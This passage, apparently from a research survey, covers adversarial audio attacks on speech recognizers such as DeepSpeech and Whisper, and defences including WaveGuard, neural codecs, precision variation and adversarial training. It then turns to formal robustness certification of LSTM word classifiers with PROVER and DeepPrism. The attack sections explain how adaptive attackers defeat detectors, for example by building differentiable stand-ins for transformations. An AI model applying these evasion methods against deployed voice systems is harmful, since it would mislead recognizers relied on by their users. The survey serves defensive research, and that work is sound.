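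Two years later, Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020), in *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, tried again with nearly the same loss. They were suspicious because the earlier attack sometimes failed even with no limit on loudness, and an attacker who can add unlimited noise should eventually succeed. If the recognizer currently writes ten letters for the first part of the audio, their target for that part is the first ten letters of the attacker's sentence. Using the first ten letters of the current full transcript instead would make the two losses conflict. They optimised for cuts at 25%, 50% and 75% together and lowered the cap on the perturbation only once it fooled both the recognizer and the check.

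This attack produced the target sentence and passed the randomised check every time. The median peak of the perturbation was 46 units, compared with 41 without a defence, so the check made the attack about 1 dB louder. Tramèr and colleagues suspect a flaw in the implementation of the earlier attack, but they could not confirm this because its code was not public.

### WaveGuard

*WaveGuard* (Hussain, Neekhara and colleagues, 2021) compares the transcript of the input audio $x$ with that of a transformed copy $g(x)$, and flags the recording if the character error rate between them exceeds a threshold. In one example, DeepSpeech transcribes an altered clip as "browse to evil dot com". After one of the transformations, the transcript is "i'm sure i don't know what you'e talking about", which is the original sentence with one letter missing. The two transcripts differ by more than half their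 characters. The unaltered clip gives the same transcript before and after the transformation, so it passes.

Hussain and colleagues tried five transformations. Three are familiar: filtering, rounding and resampling. The other two rebuild the sound from a compact description of it:

- Mel inversion computes the energy in 80 mel bands, discards everything else, and estimates a waveform that would have those energies.
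- Linear predictive coding (LPC) treats the voice as a source of sound passing through a filter, the vocal tract. It predicts each sample from the 20 before it, $x(n) = \sum_{k=1}^{20} a_k\,x(n-k) + e(n)$, keeps the weights $a_k$ for each short window, and feeds random noise through the resulting filter to make new speech.

Against unaware attackers, all five detected the targeted attacks with 95% to 100% accuracy, including the masked and room-simulated ones by Qin and colleagues. Accuracy was lower, 83% to 92%, for the universal overlay, which garbles the original sentence instead of replacing it and so leaves a smaller difference to detect.

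The adaptive attacker knew the whole system, even the random seed of the LPC noise, and added a second CTC loss so that $x+\delta$ and $g(x+\delta)$ would both give the target sentence. For rounding and filtering, it was enough to treat the transformation as if it did nothing when computing the gradient, the same trick that defeats MP3. This shortcut failed for LPC and mel inversion, so Hussain and colleagues wrote versions of those that a computer can differentiate. The results for DeepSpeech were:

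| Transformation | Average peak of δ (16-bit units) | Relative distortion | AUC of the detector |
|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | 81 | −45.3 dB | – |
| Filtering | 92 | −44.1 dB | 0.45 |
| Rounding to 6 bits | 215 | −36.7 dB | 0.11 |
| Resampling | 342 | −32.7 dB | 0.31 |
| LPC, peak limited to 500 | 500 | −29.4 dB | 0.94 |
| Mel inversion, peak limited to 500 | 500 | −29.4 dB | 0.97 |
| LPC, peak limited to 4,000 | 2,167 | −16.7 dB | 0.21 |
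| Mel inversion, peak limited to 4,000 | 2,461 | −15.1 dB | 0.48 |

Values below 0.5 mean that the altered clips looked more consistent than ordinary ones. Filtering gives almost no protection. Mel inversion forces the attacker to raise the perturbation's peak thirtyfold, to about 18% of the recording's peak, plausibly because it discards fine detail in the waveform, so the perturbation has to change the energies that carry the speech.

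This is the best result so far for any of the checks, but it comes from one attack, which the defence's own designers wrote. That attack had no masking penalty, so the −15 dB figure does not show whether listeners would notice the perturbation.

### Neural codecs and misleading gradients

More recent cleaners rebuild the audio with a trained network. AudioPure, one of the defences in the survey *Safety in Embodied AI* (2026), uses a diffusion model, a generative network that learns to remove noise. Liao and colleagues tested it on two attacks that were made for undefended Whisper-small and not adapted to AudioPure. It cut the word error rate from 61.1% to 8.4% under an ordinary gradient attack, but only from 78.8% to 42.4% under a variant designed to transfer between models.

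A neural codec compresses sound with an encoder network and restores it with a decoder. In between, it replaces the encoder's output with entries from learned lists called codebooks. Each codebook after the first approximates what the previous one left over. Suppose the encoder outputs 7.3, the first codebook contains 0, 5 and 10, and the second contains −2, 0 and 2. The codec picks 5, which leaves 2.3, and then picks 2, so the decoder receives 7. If a perturbation raises the 7.3 to 7.4, the decoder still receives 7. More codebooks preserve the speech better but also let more of the perturbation through.

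In *Attack-Dependent Robustness of Neural Audio Codecs for Adversarial ASR*, Prescott, Lertpetchpun and Narayanan (2026) passed audio through three neural codecs before it reached the base version of Whisper. The attack did not account for the codecs and changed each sample by at most about 33 units. Without a defence, it raised the word error rate from 5.3% to 38.5%. The rate under attack was between 8.9% and 11.1% with the neural codecs, and about 19% with MP3 and Opus, two conventional formats. A moderate number of codebooks seemed to work best.

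The next attacker knew about the codec but used the same shortcut as for rounding, treating the codec as if it did nothing when computing gradients. Even with a limit five times as high, this attack raised the error rate to only about 7%, doing less damage than the attacker who didn't know about the codec. Tramèr and colleagues call this kind of result a red flag, since an adaptive attack should almost always do substantially better than one that ignores the defence.

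The shortcut was indeed the problem. The codec's output stays constant until the input crosses into the range of another codebook entry, and then it jumps, so the true gradient is zero almost everywhere and the pretended one is a poor guide. Prescott and colleagues replaced the hard choice with a weighted average of all entries $e_j$ for a remainder $r$:

$$w_j = \frac{\exp\!\big(-\|r-e_j\|^2/\tau\big)}{\sum_i \exp\!\big(-\|r-e_i\|^2/\tau\big)}.$$

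In the example, with $\tau = 4$, raising the remainder from 2.3 to 2.4 moves the average from 1.54 to 1.58, whereas the hard choice stays at 2. The average therefore gives the attacker a usable gradient. The attack gradually lowers $\tau$ so that the average behaves more like the real codec, and the final test always uses the real codec.

This attack caused much higher error rates with few or moderate numbers of codebooks, and the apparent best setting largely disappeared. Prescott and colleagues did not tune the attack to each codec, so a more careful attacker might raise error rates further. They tested only untargeted attacks, and making the recognizer output a chosen sentence despite the codec could be considerably harder.

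### Changing the numerical precision

Pizarro, Narasimhan and colleagues (2026), in *Precision-Varying Prediction (PVP)*, defend a recognizer without touching the audio. Computers can run the same network with 32-bit numbers or with either of two 16-bit formats, and each rounds its calculations differently. An ordinary recording usually gives the same transcript in all three, while a finely tuned perturbation may work in only one. The defence picks a format at random for each recording. It needs no training, and Whisper's word error rate on clean speech stayed at 2.0% to 2.1%. (One model with recurrent layers fared worse, going from 2.9% to 5.8% in one of the formats.)

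In the tests, the attacker knew the model but optimised for a single format. When the defender chose the format at random, Carlini and Wagner's attack still produced the exact target sentence in between a third and nearly three quarters of trials, depending on the model. A third is about the lowest rate to expect, because the defender picks the attacker's format one time in three.

The defence helps even less against untargeted attacks, which only need to cause some error, so slightly different rounding rarely undoes them. When Liao and colleagues tested a voting version on Whisper-small, the ordinary gradient attack still caused a word error rate of 45.6%, and the error rates from two stronger attacks fell by less than two percentage points.

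Pizarro and colleagues also transcribe each recording in all three formats and flag it if the transcripts disagree. Against attackers unaware of the defence, this detector had an AUC of 0.77 to 0.86 on Whisper. An older check, which compares the transcript of the first half with that of the whole recording, reached 0.91 to 0.96 but cannot handle utterances of one or two words.

The adaptive attack averages the loss over the three formats. It succeeded on every clip of German speech, reduced the AUC to 0.47 or 0.48, and lowered the signal-to-noise ratio by only 1 to 2.4 dB. Tramèr and colleagues had used much the same method against an image defence in which three networks of different precision vote. They cut the defence's accuracy to 1.5% by averaging the networks' probabilities, whereas the original evaluation had reported 13.5% under perturbations three times as large.

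A combined defence did better. It measures how uncertain the network is about each symbol, in all three formats, and flags unusual patterns. The adaptive attack still beat it, with a detection AUC of about 0.5, but the signal-to-noise ratio dropped to between −0.5 and 3.6 dB. At −0.5 dB, the perturbation has slightly more power than the speech. The attack ran for only 1,000 steps, compared with 4,000 for the non-adaptive attacks, so a longer search might find a quieter perturbation.

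### Training the recognizer on attacks

Adversarial training creates altered recordings during training and teaches the network to transcribe them correctly. Liao and colleagues tested four versions of it on Whisper-small. The word error rate under the ordinary gradient attack fell from 61.1% to between 8% and 10%, and under the transfer variant from 78.8% to between 30% and 39%. The error rate on clean speech rose by about one percentage point, from 4.8%. (Their own feature-based attack still caused 67% to 71%.)

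Here the attacker had only the original, undefended Whisper-small. This matters most for the muting segment, which lost almost all its effect after adversarial training. Such segments had never worked on another size of Whisper unless they were retrained, so the result is little evidence of how well a segment built for the defended model would work.

Nafez, Mahdavi and colleagues (2026), in *TransferBreaker*, consider a common situation in which a company takes a public recognizer, fine-tunes it on its own recordings, and keeps the result private. The attacker has the public model and never queries the private one. Across four recognizers and three languages, with perturbations at 27 dB SNR, the average word error rates were:

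| Fine-tuning method | Clean speech | Attack built on the public model |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 16.4% | 92.6% |
| Standard adversarial training | 20.3% | 42.8% |
| TransferBreaker | 18.9% | 27.8% |

Keeping the weights secret hardly protects an ordinary fine-tuned model. More data doesn't help much either. Fine-tuning on 1,000 hours of audio instead of 30 lowered the error rate under attack by only four or five points.

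TransferBreaker trains on two kinds of altered recordings. Half are attacks on the frozen public model, the ones this attacker would use. The search for the other half relies mainly on the public model's gradient at first, then gradually gives more weight to the private model's. A further penalty, $\frac{1}{d}\|h_t(x+\delta) - h_b(x)\|_2^2$, keeps the private model's internal features $h_t$ for the altered recording close to the public model's features $h_b$ for the clean one, where $d$ is the number of features.

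An attacker who knows the method can apply it to other recordings, build a similar defended model and attack that instead. Across the six combinations of language and model tested, the error rate averaged 24% under the simple attack and 43% under the informed one. The defence still has some value, since training only on attacks against the public model left error rates of 49% to 63%. But the 27.8% in the table applies only to an attacker who doesn't know the method.

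### What an informed attacker has to pay

Tramèr and colleagues argue that resisting an attacker unaware of the defence is not hard, and that such tests are useful only as a sanity check. They examined thirteen published defences and got past every one using known techniques, even though nearly all the designers had run adaptive tests. Adaptive tests can therefore be inadequate too. The designers had often reused an attack that had broken an earlier defence without fitting it to the new one, much as the codec test reused the shortcut for rounding.

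Pizarro and colleagues argue that a defence can be useful without being unbreakable if it makes attacks difficult or obvious. Beating their combined defence takes a perturbation as powerful as the speech, which a person in the room would hear. That helps a home assistant more than a service that transcribes uploaded files nobody listens to.

Extra computation is a weaker obstacle, because an attacker with time to prepare can supply it. Against TransferBreaker, an attack that used six versions of the imitation model at once needed about twelve times as much computation and raised the error rate by only about two percentage points.

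Measurements of both kinds of added difficulty for the attacker are also only as reliable as the attack used. A perturbation with a peak of 2,461 units got past WaveGuard's mel inversion. The attack failed when limited to 1,000 units, but a better one might succeed at that limit. The first-half check looked strong for two years before a better attack reduced the extra distortion needed to evade it to 1 dB.

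A guarantee has to cover every allowed perturbation, including those no attack has found. Randomized smoothing, which combines the results for many noisy copies of an input, can provide one for some models, but the tests described here cannot. For example, if an attacker may change each of the 48,000 samples in a three-second clip by at most three units, there are $7^{48{,}000}$ possible perturbations, and a 5,000-step search tries at most 5,000 of them.

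## Proving that a spoken-word LSTM cannot be fooled

A proof can cover all of these perturbations by working with ranges of values instead of individual recordings. Suppose an attacker may change each audio sample by at most $\varepsilon$ in either direction. A program can calculate the resulting range for each spectral feature, then for each hidden unit, and finally for the score of each possible answer. The calculated ranges always contain the true ones, though they may be wider. If the correct answer has the highest score even in the worst case these ranges allow, no attack within the limit can succeed.

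Ryou and colleagues wrote such a program, PROVER, and with it obtained the first certificates for LSTMs that classify realistic speech. These networks recognize single words, so they produce one score per word and need no decoding. For a recording $s$ that the network correctly classifies as word $t$, PROVER tries to prove that

$$z_t(s') - z_j(s') > 0 \quad \text{for every } j \neq t \text{ and every } s' \text{ with } |s'_i - s_i| \le \varepsilon \text{ for all } i,$$

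where $z_j$ is the score of word $j$. The limit $\varepsilon$ comes from the relative distortion, so −80 dB lets every sample change by 0.01% of the recording's peak. A certificate applies to one recording, and another recording of the same word needs its own proof.

### Why an LSTM needs planes

PROVER can represent matrix multiplications exactly, but it has to approximate the curved functions between them. Linear relaxation replaces each curve with two straight lines, one that is never above it and one that is never below it.

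Many feed-forward networks use the ReLU function, $\max(0, z)$, for which the lines are easy to write down. *The Luna Bound Propagator for Formal Analysis of Neural Networks* (2026) sets out the usual choice. If $z$ lies between −1 and 3, the upper line, $0.75(z+1)$, joins the two ends of the curve, and the lower line is $z$ itself. The sigmoid is only slightly harder. A straight line between two of its points lies below the curve if both points are to the right of zero, where the curve flattens out, and above the curve if both are to the left.

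An LSTM also multiplies these functions together. The hidden state contains $\sigma(x)\tanh(y)$, where $x$ is the input to the output gate and $y$ is the cell state, and the cell state itself is a sum of two such products. The graph of a product is a surface over a rectangle of possible $x$ and $y$ values, so its bounds have to be planes:

$$A_l x + B_l y + C_l \;\le\; \sigma(x)\tanh(y) \;\le\; A_u x + B_u y + C_u.$$

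This surface curves upwards in some places and downwards in others, and no formula gives the tightest planes. The program also needs an upper and a lower plane for every product. Each LSTM unit has three products per time step, so a two-layer network with 32 units per layer has about 2,800 products for a 15-frame recording.

*POPQORN* (Ko, Lyu and colleagues, 2019) was the first to certify LSTMs this way. It searched for every plane by gradient descent, which is slow. On a server with 16 graphics cards, certifying 1,000 images took about four hours when the LSTM read each image in four pieces, and a day when it read each one in 14. The search is also not guaranteed to find the best plane.

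### Fitting a plane under a curved surface

PROVER replaces that search with a small problem that standard software solves exactly. To find a lower plane for $\sigma(x)\tanh(y)$, it goes through four steps:

1. Calculate the range of $x$ and the range of $y$, which together define a rectangle.
2. Pick 100 random points in the rectangle and compute the height of the surface at each.
3. Find the plane that stays at or below the surface at all 100 points and has the smallest total gap to it. This is a linear program, meaning that both the goal and the constraints are linear in the unknowns. There are only three unknowns: $A_l$, $B_l$ and $C_l$.
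4. Calculate the largest amount by which this plane rises above the surface anywhere in the rectangle, and lower the plane by that amount.

Without step 4, the result would not be a proof, because the surface might dip 0.003 below the plane between the sampled points, and an attacker could use those values.

To find the deepest dip, PROVER uses the fact that a smooth function on a rectangle reaches its minimum at a corner, at a point on an edge where the slope along the edge is zero, or at an interior point where both slopes are zero. For the interior points, setting both slopes to zero and writing $s$ for $\sigma(x)$ gives

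$$s\,(s - B_l)\,(1-s)^2 = A_l^2.$$

The left-hand side is a polynomial of degree four in $s$, so the equation has at most four solutions. The program only has to check a short list of points to compute the offset exactly. For the simpler product $\sigma(x)\,y$, any interior point with zero gradient is a saddle, so checking the edges and corners is enough.

The random sampling thus affects how tight the plane is, but not whether it is valid. Ryou and colleagues also show that as the number of samples grows, the plane approaches the one with the least volume between it and the surface.

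### Working back to the input

A single LSTM cell with one input $x$ between −1.2 and 1.2 shows how the planes combine into a proof. It has two units, and all the gates of a unit receive the same number, $v_1 = x$ or $v_2 = 0.5x + 1$. The cell starts empty, so the forget gate plays no part:

$$c = \sigma(v)\tanh(v), \qquad h = \sigma(v)\tanh(c).$$

The correct answer is unit 2, so PROVER has to prove that $h_2 - h_1$ is always positive. With a single input, we can check this by plotting the difference. It is smallest at $x = 1.2$, where it is about 0.10, so the property is true. Plotting is not possible for a real network with thousands of inputs.

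Plain intervals are too loose even here. Over the whole range of $x$, $h_2$ is at least 0.13 and $h_1$ is at most 0.43, which only proves that $h_2 - h_1$ is at least −0.30. But $h_2$ is lowest at $x = -1.2$ and $h_1$ is highest at $x = 1.2$, and $x$ cannot have both values at once.

Back-substitution, a method that PROVER takes from an earlier verifier called DeepPoly, keeps track of this connection. It writes the bound as a linear expression in the values just before the output, then replaces each of those with its own plane, until only the input is left. Where a value has a positive coefficient, the method inserts its lower plane, and where the coefficient is negative, its upper plane. With $o$, $i$ and $g$ for the inputs to the output gate, the input gate and the candidate, the planes in the example are

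$$
\begin{aligned}
h_2 &\ge 0.04\,o_2 + 0.46\,c_2 + 0.01, & c_2 &\ge 0.07\,i_2 + 0.27\,g_2 + 0.09,\\
h_1 &\le -0.09\,o_1 + 0.66\,c_1 + 0.14, & c_1 &\le -0.04\,i_1 + 0.38\,g_1 + 0.25.
\end{aligned}
$$

Inserting the planes for $c_1$ and $c_2$, and then $x$ and $0.5x+1$ for the gate inputs, gives

$$h_2 - h_1 \;\ge\; 0.196\,(0.5x+1) - 0.134\,x - 0.254 \;=\; -0.036\,x - 0.058.$$

The right-hand side is lowest at $x = 1.2$, where it is about −0.10. Ryou and colleagues report −0.11, and the rounding of the printed coefficients can explain the difference. (Their intermediate line has a constant of −0.10 instead of −0.254, evidently a misprint.) A negative bound proves nothing, although it is a clear improvement on −0.30. At $x = 1.2$, the error comes mostly from the lower planes for unit 2:

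| At $x = 1.2$ | True value | What the planes guarantee |
|---|---|---|
| $h_2$ | 0.54 | at least 0.37 |
| $h_1$ | 0.43 | at most 0.47 |
| $h_2 - h_1$ | 0.10 | at least −0.10 |

### Choosing planes to suit the proof

The plane with the smallest average gap may not give the best final bound, so PROVER computes five candidates for every plane. One candidate uses samples from the whole rectangle, and each of the other four uses samples from one of the triangles on either side of a diagonal. Every candidate must still stay below the surface over the whole rectangle, so all five are valid.

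In the example, the five lower candidates for $h_2$ include only two different planes. Plane A is the one already used, and plane B is $0.13\,o_2 + 0.63\,c_2 - 0.17$. Inserting the true values of $o_2$ and $c_2$ shows how they differ:

| | $x = -1.2$ | $x = 1.2$ |
|---|---|---|
| True $h_2$ | 0.13 | 0.54 |
| Plane A | 0.13 | 0.43 |
| Plane B | 0.03 | 0.52 |
| Learned mix | 0.06 | 0.49 |

Plane B is much worse at the left end but much better at the right end, where the margin between the two units is smallest.

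A weighted average of planes that all lie below a surface also lies below it, so PROVER can adjust the weights freely. It uses gradient descent to find weights that raise the final bound. In the example, it gives plane A a total weight of 31% and plane B 69%, so the new plane is $0.10\,o_2 + 0.58\,c_2 - 0.11$. After similar changes to the other planes, the bound becomes $h_2 - h_1 \ge 0.01$. This is well below the true minimum of 0.10, but it is positive, which completes the proof.

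In a full network, PROVER adjusts the weights for all the planes together. It takes up to 100 gradient steps for each wrong word and stops as soon as the bound is positive. A vocabulary of 35 words requires 34 such proofs, and if any of them fails, the recording is not certified. The procedure resembles an attack, except that gradient descent changes the proof instead of the audio. Every choice of weights gives a valid bound, so a poor search can miss a certificate but cannot produce a false one.

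### Bounding the spectral features

The attacker changes the waveform, so the proof also has to cover the calculation of the spectral features. Ryou and colleagues calculate them in four stages, of which only the square and the logarithm are nonlinear.

For $y = x^2$ with $x$ between $l$ and $u$, the upper line joins the two ends of the curve, and the usual lower line touches the curve at the midpoint:

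$$(u+l)\,x - \Big(\frac{u+l}{2}\Big)^2 \;\le\; x^2 \;\le\; (u+l)\,x - ul.$$

If $x$ lies between 1 and 5, the lower line is $6x - 9$, which is −3 at $x = 1$. This is a valid bound on the square, but the next curved stage takes a logarithm, which is undefined for negative numbers. PROVER therefore tilts the line so that it touches the curve further to the left. Here it uses a line very close to $4x - 4$ that is just above zero at $x = 1$. This bound is looser at $x = 5$, where it gives about 16 instead of 21 for a true value of 25. If the range of $x$ includes zero, the lower line is zero.

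The logarithm curves the other way, so the line between its end points is the lower bound and a line that touches it at the midpoint is the upper one:

$$\ln l + \frac{x-l}{u-l}\ln\frac{u}{l} \;\le\; \ln x \;\le\; \frac{2x}{u+l} - 1 + \ln\frac{u+l}{2}.$$

All these lines come from formulas, so this part of the proof takes hardly any time.

Log energy has the widest range at quiet frequencies. Suppose the perturbation can change the amplitude at some frequency by up to 1. If the amplitude is 10, the energy lies between 81 and 121, and its logarithm varies by 0.40. If the amplitude is 2, the energy lies between 1 and 9, and its logarithm varies by 2.2. The logarithm is steep at low energies, which makes quiet bands hard to bound and also makes single gradient steps overshoot there.

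Ryou and colleagues tested how much these lines contribute by replacing them with plain intervals and leaving the rest of the proof unchanged. On spoken digits, with one plane per bound, the share of certified recordings fell from 86% to 61% at −90 dB and from 70% to 20% at −80 dB. Each audio sample affects many frequencies in its frame, so the features cannot all take their worst values at once. Intervals do not capture this, just as they did not capture that $h_1$ and $h_2$ depend on the same $x$, and the resulting error grows with the perturbation.

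### How many recordings have a proof

Ryou and colleagues trained one network on recordings of six people saying digits, and another on Google's Speech Commands, which has 35 different words. Both networks summarise each frame as ten mel-band energies and pass these through a ReLU layer and two LSTM layers. The digit network has 32 units per LSTM layer and is 83.6% accurate. The command network has 50 and is 80% accurate.

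The tests used the first 100 recordings that each network classified correctly. With the learned mix of planes, PROVER certified 75% of the commands at −110 dB and 46% at −100 dB. Since the network gets a fifth of all commands wrong, 46% corresponds to about 37% of all command recordings. Spoken digits are easier to certify, partly because the correct word has nine alternatives instead of 34. With a single plane per bound, PROVER certified 70% of the digits at −80 dB. At −70 dB, it certified twice as many digits with the learned mix as with single planes.

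Lin, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Tighter Truncated Rectangular Prism Approximation for RNN Robustness Verification*, changed the goal of the linear program. Their verifier, DeepPrism, treats the upper and lower planes as the top and bottom of a block with vertical sides, and minimises

$$\alpha \cdot \text{height} + (1-\alpha)\sum_{\text{8 corners}} \big|z_{\text{corner}} - z_{\text{centre}}\big|.$$

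The height is the distance between the two planes at the centre of the rectangle, and it determines the volume of the block. The sum compares each corner with the centre of its own plane, so it grows as the planes tilt. A search over $\alpha$ gave 0.674.

Lin and colleagues argue that PROVER loses accuracy by fitting the two planes separately. However, solving for both planes together in the new formula gives the same result as solving for each separately, because every term and constraint either involves only one plane or splits into one part for each. PROVER also minimises the volume between the planes, apart from sampling error, because the gaps above and below the surface add up to the distance between the planes, so the real change in the new formula is its preference for flatter planes.

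With one plane per bound, this preference helps a great deal on some image networks but very little on speech. DeepPrism certified 72% of digits at −80 dB, compared with PROVER's 70%. On commands it certified 46% at −100 dB, compared with 44%, and both methods certified 3% at −80 dB. Dividing the rectangle more finely to get more candidate planes makes a bigger difference:

| Relative distortion | Commands, single plane | Commands, 16 subdivisions | Digits, single plane | Digits, 16 subdivisions |
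|---|---|---|---|---|
| −100 dB | 46% | 67% | – | 97% |
| −90 dB | 14% | 30% | 88% | 91% |
| −85 dB | 8% | 23% | 84% | 89% |
| −80 dB | 3% | 6% | 72% | 85% |

The version with 16 subdivisions was slower, taking about 30 times as long as the single plane for commands at −100 dB. More candidates do not always certify more commands. With the rectangle split into two triangles, DeepPrism certified only 31% of commands at −100 dB, fewer than with a single plane. The plane for the whole rectangle was still among the candidates, so the gradient search probably failed to find the best weights.

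### Faster and tighter than POPQORN

POPQORN was too slow for the speech networks, so Ryou and colleagues compared it with PROVER on images of handwritten digits. The LSTM had one layer of 32 units and read each image in seven slices. For ten images, they looked for the largest change to a single slice that each method could certify. Both versions of PROVER certified larger changes than POPQORN in every slice. For changes to the first slice, POPQORN took 2,160 seconds per image, PROVER with single planes took 65, and PROVER with the learned mix took 348.

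All three methods certified smaller changes in early slices than in late ones, because an error in bounding the first slice grows as it passes through every later step. Some of the difference may come from the network rather than the bounds, since early inputs can also have more influence on the answer. Ko and colleagues had noticed a similar pattern in an LSTM that reads the pen strokes of a digit, and attributed it to the effect of early strokes on the shape of later ones.

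Cert-RNN, another successor to POPQORN, encloses the possible values in zonotopes, which are symmetrical shapes with flat sides. Goyal and colleagues report that it gives tighter bounds than POPQORN and runs at least 19 times faster.

### Attacks and proofs on one scale

Ryou and colleagues use the same decibel measure as Carlini and Wagner, so the sizes of certified and successful perturbations can be compared. The attack on DeepSpeech had an average relative distortion of −31 dB. Most spoken digits have a certificate at −80 dB, which is 49 dB lower, so the attack's peak amplitude was about 280 times the certified limit. DeepPrism certifies two thirds of commands at −100 dB, a limit about 2,800 times smaller than the average attack's peak amplitude.

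The certified limits are also small compared with the steps in which computers store sound. The conversion below is simple arithmetic, not a measurement. It assumes 16-bit samples, the format that *Extending Adversarial Attacks to Produce Adversarial Class Probability Distributions* (2020) describes for the one-second files in Speech Commands, and a recording that uses the full range:

| Relative distortion | Largest change to a sample, in 16-bit units | What happens at this level |
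|---|---|---|
| −31 dB | 920 | average attack that makes DeepSpeech write a chosen sentence |
| −42 dB | 260 | universal overlay ruins 56% of DeepSpeech's transcripts |
| −80 dB | 3.3 | DeepPrism certifies 85% of digits and 6% of commands |
| −90 dB | 1.04 | DeepPrism certifies 91% of digits and 30% of commands |
| −100 dB | 0.33 | DeepPrism certifies 97% of digits and 67% of commands |
| −110 dB | 0.10 | PROVER certifies 75% of commands |

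At −90 dB, an attacker can move each sample up or down by one unit, the smallest change a 16-bit file can store. That allows $3^{8{,}000}$ possible versions of a one-second recording with 8,000 samples. At −100 dB, the limit is a third of a unit. If the attacker has to supply a 16-bit file and the network reads its samples directly, the only file within that limit is the original, so there are no altered files for the certificate to rule out.

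Many recordings do not use the full range, which makes the limits even smaller. If the peak is 10,000 units, −80 dB corresponds to a single unit. However, the command network first converts the audio from 16,000 samples per second to 8,000. This conversion can combine neighbouring samples, so whole-unit changes in the file can become fractions of a unit by the time they reach the part that PROVER analyses.

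### Why the gap is hard to interpret

The 49 dB figure compares different networks and tasks. DeepSpeech transcribes whole sentences, and the attack had to get every letter of a chosen sentence right. The certificates concern small word classifiers and rule out any wrong word. An attacker who only wants some wrong answer usually needs a quieter perturbation, so the gap for a single network and task is probably smaller.

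The universal overlay of Neekhara and colleagues is a slightly fairer comparison, because it isn't designed to produce a particular sentence. At −42 dB it is 38 dB above the −80 dB limit, or about 80 times the amplitude. But one overlay has to work on every recording, which is harder than altering each recording separately.

Attacks on single commands come much closer. Alzantot and colleagues let their genetic search change each sample by up to 255 units, which is −42 dB for a recording at full range. In later tests by Yang and colleagues, the same kind of attack succeeded 84% of the time with changes of at most 5 units, which is −76 dB at full range or −66 dB for a recording that peaks at 10,000 units. DeepPrism certifies 30% of commands at −90 dB, only 14 to 24 dB lower. The attacked network was convolutional, so this does not prove that the LSTM is equally weak, but it suggests that some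 commands have no certificate at −80 dB because an attack at that level would work.

A recording may lack a certificate because an attacker can change it to fool the network, or because the planes were too loose, as in the one-cell example before PROVER adjusted the weights. *Neural Network Verification with Branch-and-Bound for General Nonlinearities* (2024) gives an idea of how often loose planes are the reason. It tests the hardest of PROVER's image networks, the one that reads seven slices, and allows every pixel to change by 0.01. PROVER certified 63 of 100 images. The general-purpose verifier α,β-CROWN, which adjusts its planes in a different way, certified 82.

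A new method called GenBaB raised this to 84 with branch-and-bound, which splits the range of an internal value and proves each part separately. If a value lies between −2 and 2, the program can prove the property first for −2 to 0 and then for 0 to 2, because the planes fit the shorter ranges more closely. A known attack made certification impossible for at most two of the 100 images. So at least 21 of the 37 images that PROVER could not certify were safe, and the status of 14 remained unknown after the best proof and the attack.

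Ko and colleagues measured both sides on the same LSTMs. For images of handwritten digits, they calculated the largest change per pixel that POPQORN could certify and compared it with the size of the changes in a gradient-based attack:

| Pieces per image (LSTM with 32 units) | Certified change | Successful attack | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.0202 | 0.2546 | 13 |
| 7 | 0.0165 | 0.2635 | 16 |
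| 14 | 0.0099 | 0.3148 | 32 |

These ratios correspond to 22, 24 and 30 dB, so a large gap can appear even when the attack and the proof concern the same network and the same images. The smallest change that actually fools the network lies somewhere in that gap. PROVER's tighter planes have already narrowed it by raising the size of change that can be proven safe.

Nobody has published such a comparison for the speech networks. Attacking the word classifiers would show how many of the uncertified recordings are vulnerable, but neither Ryou and colleagues nor Lin and colleagues report attacking their own.

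The ratio in the table grows with the number of steps because each step adds to the error in the bounds. PROVER has the same problem. When every pixel could change by 0.01, it certified 91% of images for a network that reads four slices, but only 63% for a similar network that reads seven. The spoken digits average 15 frames, but a three-second sentence has 150 at DeepSpeech's frame rate, so its bounds would be looser still.

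## Proofs for long sequences and whole transcriptions

The certificates from PROVER and DeepPrism cover only single words. A proof for a short sentence has to hold for about 150 steps, compared with 15 for a word. The output is also a string of letters instead of one label, so someone has to decide exactly what the proof should show.

### How bounding error builds up

A verifier bounds each hidden state using its bounds on the previous one. Any slack in the old bounds passes through the recurrent weights, and replacing the curved functions with lines or planes adds more. For a network with one hidden unit, the error roughly follows

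$$e_t = a\,e_{t-1} + g, \qquad e_0 = 0,$$

where $g$ is the slack that each step adds and $a$ is the size of the recurrent weight times the slope of the bounding line. With $g = 0.01$:

| $a$ | Error after 15 steps | Error after 150 steps |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.08 | 0.10 |
| 1.0 | 0.15 | 1.5 |
| 1.1 | 0.32 | about 160,000 |

The state of a tanh unit always lies between −1 and 1, so a bound with an error of 1.5 is nearly useless. A factor of 1.1 might still allow a proof for a single word, but it is too large for a sentence. In practice $g$ also grows, because lines fit a curve less closely over a wider range, and the looser fit widens the next range.

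### One bound for every time step

Jacoby, Barrett and Katz (2020), in *Verifying Recurrent Neural Networks using Invariant Inference*, avoid unfolding the network. They look for an invariant, a statement about the hidden state that is true at the start and stays true after every further step. Their example is a network with one ReLU unit that adds up its inputs:

$$h_t = \max(0,\ h_{t-1} + x_t), \qquad h_0 = 0.$$

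Suppose every input lies between −3 and 3, and we want to prove that the state stays below 16 for five steps. Unfolding would require five copies of the network, but we can instead prove by induction that $h_t \le 3t$. This holds at the start, where both sides are zero. If it holds after step $t$, the next state is at most $3t + 3 = 3(t+1)$, so it also holds after step $t+1$. The state is therefore at most 15 after five steps.

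To find the 3, Jacoby and colleagues restrict the search to bounds of the form $h_t \le \alpha t$ and choose $\alpha$ by binary search. With $\alpha = 2$ the induction fails, since a state of $2t$ can grow to $2t+3$, which is more than $2(t+1)$. With $\alpha = 4$ the induction works, but the bound is too weak because it allows a state of 16 after four steps and 19 after five. Any $\alpha$ with $3 \le \alpha < 3.25$ gives a bound that is both true and strong enough.

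Each attempt requires checking that the bound still holds after another time step and that it implies the desired property. Both checks involve a network the size of a single time step, regardless of sequence length. Layers with several recurrent units are harder because each unit's bound depends on the others', so the method has to solve for all the slopes together.

On a small speaker-recognition network, Jacoby and colleagues proved a property over 180 time steps in 2.5 seconds, while RNSVerify, an earlier tool that unfolds the network, had not finished after 24 hours.

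They then tried six larger networks, each with about 220 neurons, which choose between 20 speakers. For sequences of 2 to 20 steps, they proved 1,919 of 2,850 properties and could not settle the other 931. Each proof compared the correct speaker only with the runner-up, so it did not rule out a switch to a third speaker. The inputs were 25 random points, each held constant over time, whereas the features in a real recording change from frame to frame, and an invariant would have to hold throughout.

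The straight-line bounds also loosen as sequences get longer, because they allow the state to grow at every step, whereas its real values typically level off. The method proved fewer properties for longer sequences.

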